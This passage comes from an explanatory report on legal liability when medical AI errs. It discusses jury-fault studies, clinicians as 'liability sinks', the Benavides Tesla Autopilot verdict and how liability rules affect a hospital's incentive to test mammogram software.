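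Participants also tended to blame whoever could and should have prevented the harm. When they thought one party had a greater duty and ability to prevent it than another, they gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares of fault had been shuffled at random. But none of the cases took place in a hospital, and participants read short descriptions and decided alone, while real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other.

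Two other studies from 2026 did concern hospitals. The University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science reports that people were more likely to hold a hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when a harmful event involved AI than when it involved only a human physician. The reaction was weaker when the physician actively worked with the AI instead of simply relying on it.

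These results give hospitals a reason to keep doctors involved, but also to exaggerate how thorough their involvement is. A radiologist who tells patients that she checks every AI result may reassure them even if she has 20 seconds for each image. People's stated intentions are also only a rough guide to how many would sue.

### Are clinicians "liability sinks"?

Lawton and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence*, argue that clinicians could absorb the legal consequences of AI errors as a heat sink absorbs heat. The patient sues the clinician because the clinician made the final decision, even though she had little influence over the software. This is the legal counterpart of Elish's moral crumple zone. It could happen in the mammogram case because the patient can get the image and an expert's opinion fairly easily, while a claim about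 the software needs data from many other patients.

Courts have decided too few cases about medical AI to establish a pattern of clinicians being held liable when the system was wrong. But most malpractice claims end before a judgment, often in a confidential settlement, so the small number of decided cases is only weak evidence that clinicians are safe from liability.

The word "liability" also refers to several kinds of loss. In England, a radiologist employed by the health service does not normally pay the damages herself, because her hospital is liable and a public scheme covers the cost. She may still face a disciplinary inquiry and years of worry. A self-employed American radiologist may also face higher insurance premiums.

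*Benavides* supports both sides. The jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver but still found Tesla partly at fault. Tesla had won an earlier trial in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Neither driver is much like a radiologist who looked carefully at an image and missed a faint shadow. The sink argument therefore describes a plausible risk, and the first medical verdicts will be better evidence about it than verdicts in car crash cases.

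### Whether liability makes anyone look harder

Liability can encourage the party with the best information to look for faults, but only if that party must pay for harm from faults it failed to find. Suppose a hospital can spend £100,000 on testing its mammogram software, which has a one in five chance of containing a fault. The fault would cause £2 million of harm unless the hospital found and corrected it.

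| What the hospital has to pay for | Expected cost of not testing |
|---|---|
| Harm from any fault it should have found | £400,000 |
| Harm only from faults it knew about | Nothing |
| Harm from any fault it should have found, but patients claim for only a tenth of the harm | £40,000 |

The test is worth its cost to the hospital only in the first row. The last row may be the most realistic for missed diagnoses, because a patient whose cancer is found late often has no reason to suspect the software. A stricter legal standard would change little if she never learns that she has a claim.

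Testing also creates evidence. If the hospital's own report shows a sensitivity of 70% and managers do nothing for six months, that report will be the patient's best evidence. A lawyer might therefore advise the hospital not to commission it. The EU directive gives developers less reason to avoid testing, since they cannot defend themselves by saying they never checked. But it requires them to disclose only evidence they hold, so a court cannot order them to hand over a test they never ran.

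Business groups and plaintiffs' lawyers disagree about how liability affects innovation, and both have a financial interest in the answer. In the appeal over the Tesla crash, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies argue that the verdict punishes a company for adding one safety technology without adding more, so companies will add none. They also point out that extra features carry risks, since a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may stop for something that is not there and be hit from behind. An association of plaintiffs' attorneys replies that liability encourages companies to build better and safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

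The Chamber's argument is most persuasive about technology that was rare in 2019, such as braking for hazards outside the lane. It is less persuasive about keeping Autopilot off roads Tesla had not designed it for, because the company already knew those limits. Liability for ignoring known limits gives developers a reason to act on what they know, but it could also tempt them to disclose fewer limits unless a regulator requires disclosure.

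Lawmakers could make testing less risky for hospitals by barring patients from using an internal test as proof of negligence if the hospital acted on the result within, say, 30 days. Patients would still have access to the images and logs. A hospital that discovered the fall to 70% and switched the software off would then be in a better legal position than one that had never tested it.
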